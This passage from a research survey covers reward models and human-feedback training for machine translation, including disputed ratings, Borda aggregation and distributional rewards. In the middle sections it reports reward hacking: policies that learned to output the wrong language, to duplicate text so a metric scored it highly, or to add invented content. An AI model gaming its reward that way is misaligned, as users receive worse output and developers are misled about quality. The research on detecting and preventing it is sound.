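Old logs are also harder to use when the new system is better than the one people corrected. Editors stay close to the text they are correcting, so a corrected version of the old system's output may be worse overall than what the new model writes, but better in some respects, such as following a company's style guide. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, faced this problem at Amazon, where collecting new corrections for every model would cost too much.

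Their method aims to teach the model what the editors objected to without making it copy what they wrote. It lowers the probability of both the old translation and its correction, but lowers the old translation's more. One penalty keeps the model close to its own output, and another limits how far its choice of each word can shift. On English–Hindi, professional translators found that the share of segments passing all seven quality checks rose by 13.8 percentage points, mainly through better style and fluency, though accuracy fell by 3.5 points. According to an automatic judge, the share rose by 14.9 points, while it fell by 0.4 points with ordinary DPO.

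By contrast, BLEU measured against the editors' corrections fell from 37.4 to 36.4 with the new method. Plain imitation of the corrections raised it to 45.8, although by the automatic judge's count only 1.8 points more segments passed every check. The two measures differed partly because Amazon's style guide called for everyday words borrowed from English, such as a Hindi spelling of "enter", while the corrections often kept the old system's formal Hindi.

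At eBay, too, imitation earned by far the highest BLEU scores, and nobody checked whether people preferred the results. The comparison with Amazon isn't exact, because Amazon's references were corrections of the same kind as the training data, which favoured imitation. But it is still a good reason not to assume that eBay's six BLEU points reflect an equally large improvement in translation quality.

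These editors are paid professionals, not ordinary users. Developers of general-purpose chatbots have gone further with feedback from ordinary users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the message a user writes after an unsatisfactory answer. It compares how probable each word of the answer is with and without that message, and treats words that the message makes less probable as mistakes. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports improvements from users' conversations, but it trained on a fixed log, as the eBay researchers did, and leaves live learning to future work.

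Results with this kind of feedback are mixed. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on it improved scores on one benchmark but not on a harder one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) had more success with a reward model that predicts whether users will react to an answer with a heart. Across ten past chatbot updates, the predicted rate of hearts correlated with the actual rate at 0.95. The paper still advises against using that reward model on its own, because it mostly captures a positive tone.

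## Reward models built from ratings that disagree

The Heidelberg group trained a reward model because 800 ratings were too few to learn from directly. GRPO needs far more ratings than that. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu and colleagues drew eight translations for each of 250 sentences, which comes to 2,000 rewards for every language direction they trained on. Few developers could pay people for that many ratings, so developers usually use a learned metric, a model that other researchers have already trained on human ratings to score new translations. The best-known examples, COMET and MetricX, were both trained on ratings collected for WMT.

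Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that metrics of this kind and reward models do the same job under different names. To show this, he tested CometKiwi, a 2022 relative of COMET that needs no reference translation, on a benchmark for reward models. The task is to pick whichever of two translations people rated higher. On hard English–Chinese pairs, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time and GPT-4o 80%. On hard German–English pairs, CometKiwi was right 59% of the time and GPT-4o 71%. But the benchmark's makers chose the hard pairs by the difference between their human scores, so the two translations in each pair presumably had similar scores. With another group of raters, some of the "right" answers might well have been different.

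### What happens to a disputed rating

COMET converts the source and the translation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A small network then turns these lists, their differences and their products into a score. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to bring the scores $f_\theta$ as close as possible to the human ratings $R_i$:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( f_\theta(x_i, y_i) - R_i \big)^2$$

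COMET is fitted by ordinary least squares, so with enough data it approximates the average rating of WMT's raters. It doesn't need several ratings of each translation, because chance errors cancel over many similar translations. But it gives each translation a single score, whether or not the raters agreed.

Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *COMET-poly*, write the human score as a function of the source and the translation alone, but note that raters judge each translation in light of others they have read. Their small COMET model, trained without references, had a correlation of only 0.105 with human scores on WMT's 2024 data. Giving it a similar translation of the same sentence raised the correlation to 0.160, and adding that translation's human score raised it to 0.267. The extra score may help by showing how hard the sentence was to translate and, if the same person rated both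 translations, how lenient that rater was.

In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) first train the metric MetricX-25 on standardised ratings. They combine the ratings of each translation, presumably by averaging them, and cut off the result at −1 and +1. If they do average the ratings, a translation that two raters score +2 and 0 gets the same target as one that both score +1, so the metric can't learn that the raters disagreed about the first translation.

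Converting scores into preferences removes more information. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Remedy-R*, trained a metric that writes a short analysis of two translations and then scores each from 0 to 100. They took the translation with the higher human score as the correct answer and discarded pairs with equal scores. The metric is rewarded only if its scores put the two translations in the same order as the human scores. If people gave 91 and 90 and the metric gives 90 and 91, it gets no reward, although both its scores are within a point of the human ones.

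When the order is right, a penalty for distance from the human scores reduces the reward. Tan and colleagues made this penalty lenient towards small errors because human scores are often inconsistent, particularly for translations of similar quality. They didn't make the same allowance for the order, though it is just as doubtful when the scores are close. Discarding exact ties doesn't solve this. Song and colleagues' raters called two translations "about the same" more than twice as often as their separate error marks produced ties. Many of the 60,000 pairs in Remedy-R's training data may therefore be translations that raters would call about the same, with an arbitrary winner. Remedy-R still did about as well as the leading metrics on WMT's tests, so a metric can evidently learn to rank translations despite such labels, but they also train it to treat one of any two translations as better.

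Benchmarks for judging metrics can hide disagreement between raters. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) removed items on which raters strongly disagreed from its benchmark for Indian languages and averaged two ratings for the rest. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) leaves rater disagreement out of its statistical model for simplicity. Both choices are reasonable for comparing metrics, but neither study can show how a metric scores a translation on which raters disagree.

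### Cohere's switch to synthetic labels

In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) report a case where human labels seem to have helped little. Their company, Cohere, wanted its translation model to find errors in translations as well as to translate. Training on human error marks alone made the model only slightly better than the baseline and left it far behind the best models. They suggest that inconsistent marks may be the reason, and they switched to marks from a strong language model.

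The explanation is plausible, given how rarely raters mark the same words, but the paper doesn't test it and gives no figures for this preliminary experiment. The human marks could also have failed because they were incomplete. WMT's raters probably missed many errors, as the results of Popov and colleagues suggest, and a detector trained on incomplete marks will learn to overlook errors. Marks from a single model are probably easier to learn because they follow one standard. But that standard may still be wrong, and where readers legitimately differ, training on the model's marks replaces their various opinions with the model's.

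### Errors that no rater would dispute

Liu and colleagues wanted to improve translation into languages with few reference translations, so they trained on untranslated text and used MetricX as the reward. Its scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. A Korean translation scored −2.36, equivalent to about two minor errors, and an English paraphrase scored −3.08. A Chinese translation that added a clause about athletes not having to worry about safety scored −2.05, the best of the three.

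A policy trained on these scores will learn to exploit such flaws. Liu and colleagues started with LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, which produced the wrong language 7.67% of the time. After training on the metric alone, it did so 92.43% of the time. A much smaller model learned to write its translation twice, and eventually did so every time. MetricX can also score a translation against a reference, which is included as extra text in the same input, so it apparently treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference.

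This is reward hacking, a different problem from ambiguous ratings. Human raters would agree that a Korean translation is wrong when someone asked for Chinese, so the error is in the learned metric. But even careful raters can keep disagreeing about "PM" and "head of government".

*RIVAL*, by Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), supports this distinction because it describes reward hacking without any human disagreement. They trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations of video subtitles to those of a weaker model. Since GPT-4o always counted as the better translator, the labels never conflicted, and the reward model chose correctly 99.5% of the time. They then used it to train the weaker model. The rewards kept rising, but the translations, as judged by GPT-4o, improved at first and then got worse, and the weaker model added content that was not in the original. Li and colleagues attribute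 this to the reward model having seen only the weaker model's early output, so they alternate between training the weaker model and retraining the reward model on its latest translations.

Liu and colleagues added two checks instead. One identifies the language of the output. The other looks for words in the source and the translation that match in meaning. If $m$ is the number of words in the source, $n$ the number in the translation and $k$ the number of matches, then

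$$P = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{k}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Added content lowers $P$, and missing content lowers $R$. The complete reward is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong} \\ r_{\text{MetricX}}(x,y) + 20\,F_1(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a source has ten words, and nine of them have a match in a ten-word translation. $F_1$ is 0.9, which adds 18 points. If the policy pads the translation with five invented words, $P$ falls to 0.6 and $F_1$ to 0.72, which adds only 14.4 points. The padding loses 3.6 points, so it no longer increases the total reward unless it raises the metric's score by more than that.

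The table shows the effect of each check. The last two rows are averages for translation from seven languages. spBLEU is a version of BLEU for many languages, and xCOMET is another learned metric. Liu and colleagues assigned xCOMET's lowest score to any output in the wrong language.

| | Before training | MetricX alone | With language check | With both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language (%) | 7.67 | 92.43 | 3.96 | 4.44 |
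| Average length (references: 62.0) | 83.0 | 40.0 | 79.1 | 65.2 |
| spBLEU | 15.73 | 1.47 | 12.38 | 18.11 |
| xCOMET | 65.73 | 0.01 | 70.84 | 70.25 |

The policy trained with only the language check still produced too much text, and its spBLEU fell below the starting value. But its xCOMET score was slightly higher than that of the policy trained with both checks, so a developer who relied on xCOMET would have kept the worse reward.

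People also compared translations by the final system with those by the original one. They preferred the final system in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani–Portuguese and 51% for English–Kannada, and the original in about 24% and 10%. This is good evidence that the complete method improves translation, but not that 20 is the right weight for matching words. Liu and colleagues chose that value by spBLEU, although both learned metrics gave lower scores at 20 than at zero. Rewarding matched words is meant to stop undisputed errors, but it presumably also favours literal translations over free ones, a preference on which careful readers disagree.

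Cohere had a milder version of the same problem when it used a language model as the judge in reinforcement learning. The average quality score over 14 languages went from 80.1% to 80.0%. Accuracy improved, but quality fell in a few languages with little training data, where Kocmi and colleagues say the judge was weak. A short round of preference training on the affected languages and skills raised the average to 81.8%. A language model also produced the quality scores, so they could share some of the judge's weaknesses.

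### How preference training combines opinions

Even a metric without such flaws would have to combine the opinions of people who disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference training combines them by Borda count, which scores each translation by its average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. With three or more translations, the result can contradict both the majority and the average rating.

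In this invented example, five readers rate three translations of a title. Three readers like abbreviations, and the other two dislike them so much that they would accept a clumsy phrase instead.

| | Three readers | Two readers | Mean | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PM | 5 | 3 | 4.2 | 0.60 |
| head of government | 3 | 5 | 3.8 | 0.70 |
| chief of the government | 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 0.20 |

"PM" has the highest mean, and three in five readers prefer it to each of the others, so its Borda count (its average share of the votes) is 0.60. "Head of government" gets 40% of the votes against "PM" but 100% against "chief of the government", so its Borda count is 0.70. A reward model trained on these readers' choices will therefore score "head of government" highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that preference training can order outputs differently from their means even when a majority agrees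 with the means on every pair.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that a reward model's ranking of translations depends on how often each alternative appears in the comparisons, however much data there is. In the example, suppose "PM" and "head of government" appear equally often. If the clumsy "chief of the government", which nobody ranks first, makes up more than a fifth of the translations that readers compare, "head of government" wins, and if it makes up less, "PM" wins. The alternatives usually come from whichever systems a developer happened to have, so replacing a weak system with a better one could reverse a reward model's preference between two unchanged translations, even if every reader's opinion of them stayed the same.

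The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three readers who like "PM" falsely claim to prefer "chief of the government" to "head of government", the count for "head of government" falls to 0.40 and "PM" wins. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but a company's users might if they knew that their feedback trained the system.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the mean from such comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them. In the example, if the two readers who dislike abbreviations gave "PM" one star instead of three, its mean would fall to 3.4, below the 3.8 for "head of government". But they already ranked "PM" last, so their choices would stay the same, and an algorithm given only choices can't distinguish the two situations.

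The problem disappears in some conditions. A rater's leniency doesn't affect a comparison, because it adds the same amount to both translations' scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, except for some unusual distributions, preference training ranks outputs in the same order as their mean scores if deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. Chance variation may roughly meet this condition, but differences in taste usually don't, because some translations divide readers more than others.

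Shirali and colleagues argue that a policy for a mixed population should maximise the average reward over types of user. Learning this average requires some information about who made each choice, but even a little helps. Two choices by the same person help to estimate how much people differ, and Shirali and colleagues use this estimate to correct direct preference optimisation approximately. With a choice from every type of user on every pair, they can find the best policy exactly, but only by discarding all the pairs on which the types disagree. They proved that no direct method of this kind can use those pairs and still find the best policy reliably. In translation, discarding them would remove the evidence about taste. To avoid this, they suggest training a separate reward model for each group, which takes more resources.

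Star ratings avoid part of this difficulty because they record how much better a reader finds one translation than another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly argues for richer feedback, such as three possible answers instead of the usual two, when groups of people have different preferences.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

A reward model can also predict how widely opinions vary. In the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, *distributional preference learning*, the model gives each output a distribution of scores instead of one score. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the predicted probability that people prefer A to B is

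$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left( \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}} \right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of choices will favour A. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts 64%. Training chooses the means and spreads that best explain all the comparisons together.

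The developer then has to decide what the policy should maximise. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a low percentile of the distribution, so that an output scores well only if nearly everyone would find it good. Suppose all five readers in the example give "prime minister" four stars. "PM" has the higher mean, 4.2 against 4, but some readers give it only three stars. A policy that maximises the mean writes "PM", and one that maximises the tenth percentile writes "prime minister". Maximising a low percentile makes sense for medical instructions, where a reader who misunderstands may come to harm, but in fiction it would let a few objectors rule out phrases that most readers love.

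The evidence comes from chatbots. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model on preferences from raters who had chosen the more helpful answer and raters who had chosen the less harmful one, with no labels to separate the two. The conflict showed in the model's scores, which explained 53% of the variation in the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% when it was trained on one kind of preference at a time. They then tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. A distributional model that used the first percentile did so for 13.4%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two points lower.

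This is encouraging, but the test only compared existing answers, and the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is much starker than most disagreements about translation. The impossibility result also still applies. If choices alone can't identify the mean, the means and spreads that a model learns from them may be wrong.

Some translation metrics also report a spread. In *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation*, Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues (2021) ran COMET many times with random parts of the network switched off, or trained several copies of it, and measured how much the scores varied. In one example, the sentence to translate was "She said, 'That's not going to work.'" COMET gave a poor Russian translation 0.586, while people had given it −0.815 on the same scale. The new version gave it 0.149, with a 95% interval from −0.92 to 1.22. It gave a good translation 1.023,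 with a narrower interval from 0.673 to 1.374.

Glushkova and colleagues suggest using such intervals to estimate the risk that a translation falls below a quality threshold. With a threshold of zero and their assumption of a normal distribution, the poor translation has a risk of about 39% and the good one practically none. A policy could minimise this risk instead of maximising the score. But the interval measures how much the copies of the metric differ, not how much people differ. The copies might all give a translation its average rating, producing a narrow interval, even if half the readers hate it.

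Such a spread might at least warn of reward hacking, if the copies disagreed about unfamiliar output. Zerva, Glushkova and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation*, found that it isn't reliable for this either. On English–Russian data, both methods reported less uncertainty about TED talks than about news, although the metric had learned from news. The paper therefore separates uncertainty due to the metric's ignorance from uncertainty due to the ratings. When several people have rated a translation, it trains the metric to predict their mean $\mu^*$ and their variance $\sigma^{*2}$ by minimising a quantity that, apart from constants, equals

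$$\log \hat\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^{*2} + (\hat\mu - \mu^*)^2}{\hat\sigma^2}$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the predictions. Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat\sigma^2$ to zero gives

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \sigma^{*2} + (\mu^* - \hat\mu)^2$$

so the best prediction of the variance is the raters' own variance plus the square of the metric's error about the mean. If three people give a translation 60, 80 and 100, their mean is 80 and their standard deviation is 20. A metric that predicts 80 does best to report a standard deviation of 20, and one that predicts 70 does best to report about 22.

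This is the most direct way to keep disagreement in a translation metric, but it is difficult to use as a reward. If the policy maximises the mean minus one standard deviation, the translation above gets 60. Another translation, which the raters gave 64, 65 and 66, gets a higher reward of 64, although two of the three raters scored the first one much higher. That ranking is right if the rater who gave 60 had noticed a missing sentence that the others overlooked, but wrong if that rater just dislikes contractions. The variance is the same in both cases, so the developer needs to know why the raters disagreed before deciding whether to penalise the disagreement.

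Zerva and colleagues report that their methods predict uncertainty better than the 2021 methods, and with less computation, on data covering 16 language pairs. Both papers evaluated metrics, but neither used them to train a translation system. The approach needs several ratings per translation, which most of WMT's 2026 data lacks.

### Counting how many editors object

A single score for a sentence doesn't show which words people disagree about. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used machine translations into Italian and Dutch that six professional editors had each corrected. They counted how many editors had changed each word and tested whether automatic error detectors could predict the count.

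The detectors' scores correlated more strongly with the counts as the number of editors increased. With only one editor, the better detectors' results were too uncertain to rank them, so which one came first could depend on whose corrections the researchers used. When the researchers treated each editor's changes in turn as the standard, the best of the trained detectors did about as well as the other editors on average. It scored higher on one measure (0.33 against 0.28) and lower on another (0.37 against 0.41).

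This suggests a reward that penalises each word by the share of editors who would change it. If all six would correct a wrong date, the penalty is a full point. If two would replace "PM", it is a third of a point. A policy that maximises this reward minimises the number of words a randomly chosen editor would change, which is a useful aim for a translation agency. The counts also distinguish a smaller problem like "PM" from a larger one like the wrong date, which a yes-or-no mark from one editor can't do.

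The reward would still need protection against hacking. An editor can't mark a word that isn't there, so the policy could avoid every penalty by leaving text out. Tan and colleagues mention omissions as a general weakness of marking errors in the translation. A policy trained on the detectors' marks would also often escape a penalty because the detectors miss many errors. In another English–Italian test, the standard versions of xCOMET found only about 26% to 32% of the words that an editor had changed. Sarti and colleagues found many more by using the model's probabilities for each error instead of its yes-or-no labels. They tested only detectors, so we don't yet know whether such a reward would improve a policy.

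### Rewards for a stated reader or purpose

If people disagree because they want different things, a developer can tell the system what the reader wants. Both the reward model and the policy then receive an additional input $u$, which describes the reader or the purpose, and training aims for

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,u)} \left[\, \hat r(x,y,u) \,\right]$$

This makes part of the hidden context visible. In the earlier cycle of three raters, every translation averaged four stars. With the rater's identity as an input, the system could give each rater their favourite translation and earn five stars every time.

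MetricX-25 already takes a little of this information as input. Its input includes the source and target languages, which earlier versions did not receive, and the regional variety where that matters. One example input specifies British English, with "draught" in the reference and "draft" in the translation, so the metric could learn to penalize "draft" in British English but not in American English. The input also specifies whether to predict an MQM or an ESA score. With this label, a single model trained on both kinds of rating did about as well on each as a model trained on that kind alone.

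Cohere trained its model to follow a glossary, in which a customer lists the translations it wants for particular terms. For each document, a language model proposed different but equally valid translations of the names and terms, then rewrote the reference translation to use them. Cohere used the new terms as the glossary and trained the model to prefer the rewritten version to the original, which would have been a perfectly good translation without that glossary. Since the two versions differ only in these terms, the preference teaches the model only to follow the glossary. Half the documents also had irrelevant entries in their glossaries, so that the model wouldn't learn to insert every term it was given.

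On a terminology test, the finished model scored 89.7, compared with 68.7 for Command A+, a general model built on the same foundation. Their training differed in many other ways, so the glossary data may not account for the whole difference, and some general models from other companies scored slightly higher than the finished model. Still, the method produces reliable preferences without human ratings, because the glossary determines which version is right. Cohere treated formality similarly. It collected social-media-style texts in eight languages that mark formality clearly, had a language model label each text as formal, informal or ambivalent, and trained its system to produce the text when given the matching instruction. The paper gives no separate result for formality.

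Many readers couldn't describe their own taste the way a customer can write down a glossary. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* proposes a general method that infers a hidden description of each user and trains the reward model and the policy to depend on it. A translation service could use this method to infer from a few of a reader's choices that they dislike abbreviations, and then maximise that reader's predicted rating rather than the average.

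Personal rewards need enough feedback from each person to tell a lasting preference from a chance answer, and the Heidelberg raters often contradicted their own earlier answers. Personal rewards also can't help when many people read the same translation, as in a newspaper, or when a website serves a new visitor it may know nothing about. As Shirali and colleagues point out, a system that can't tell which type of user it is serving needs a single policy for everyone.
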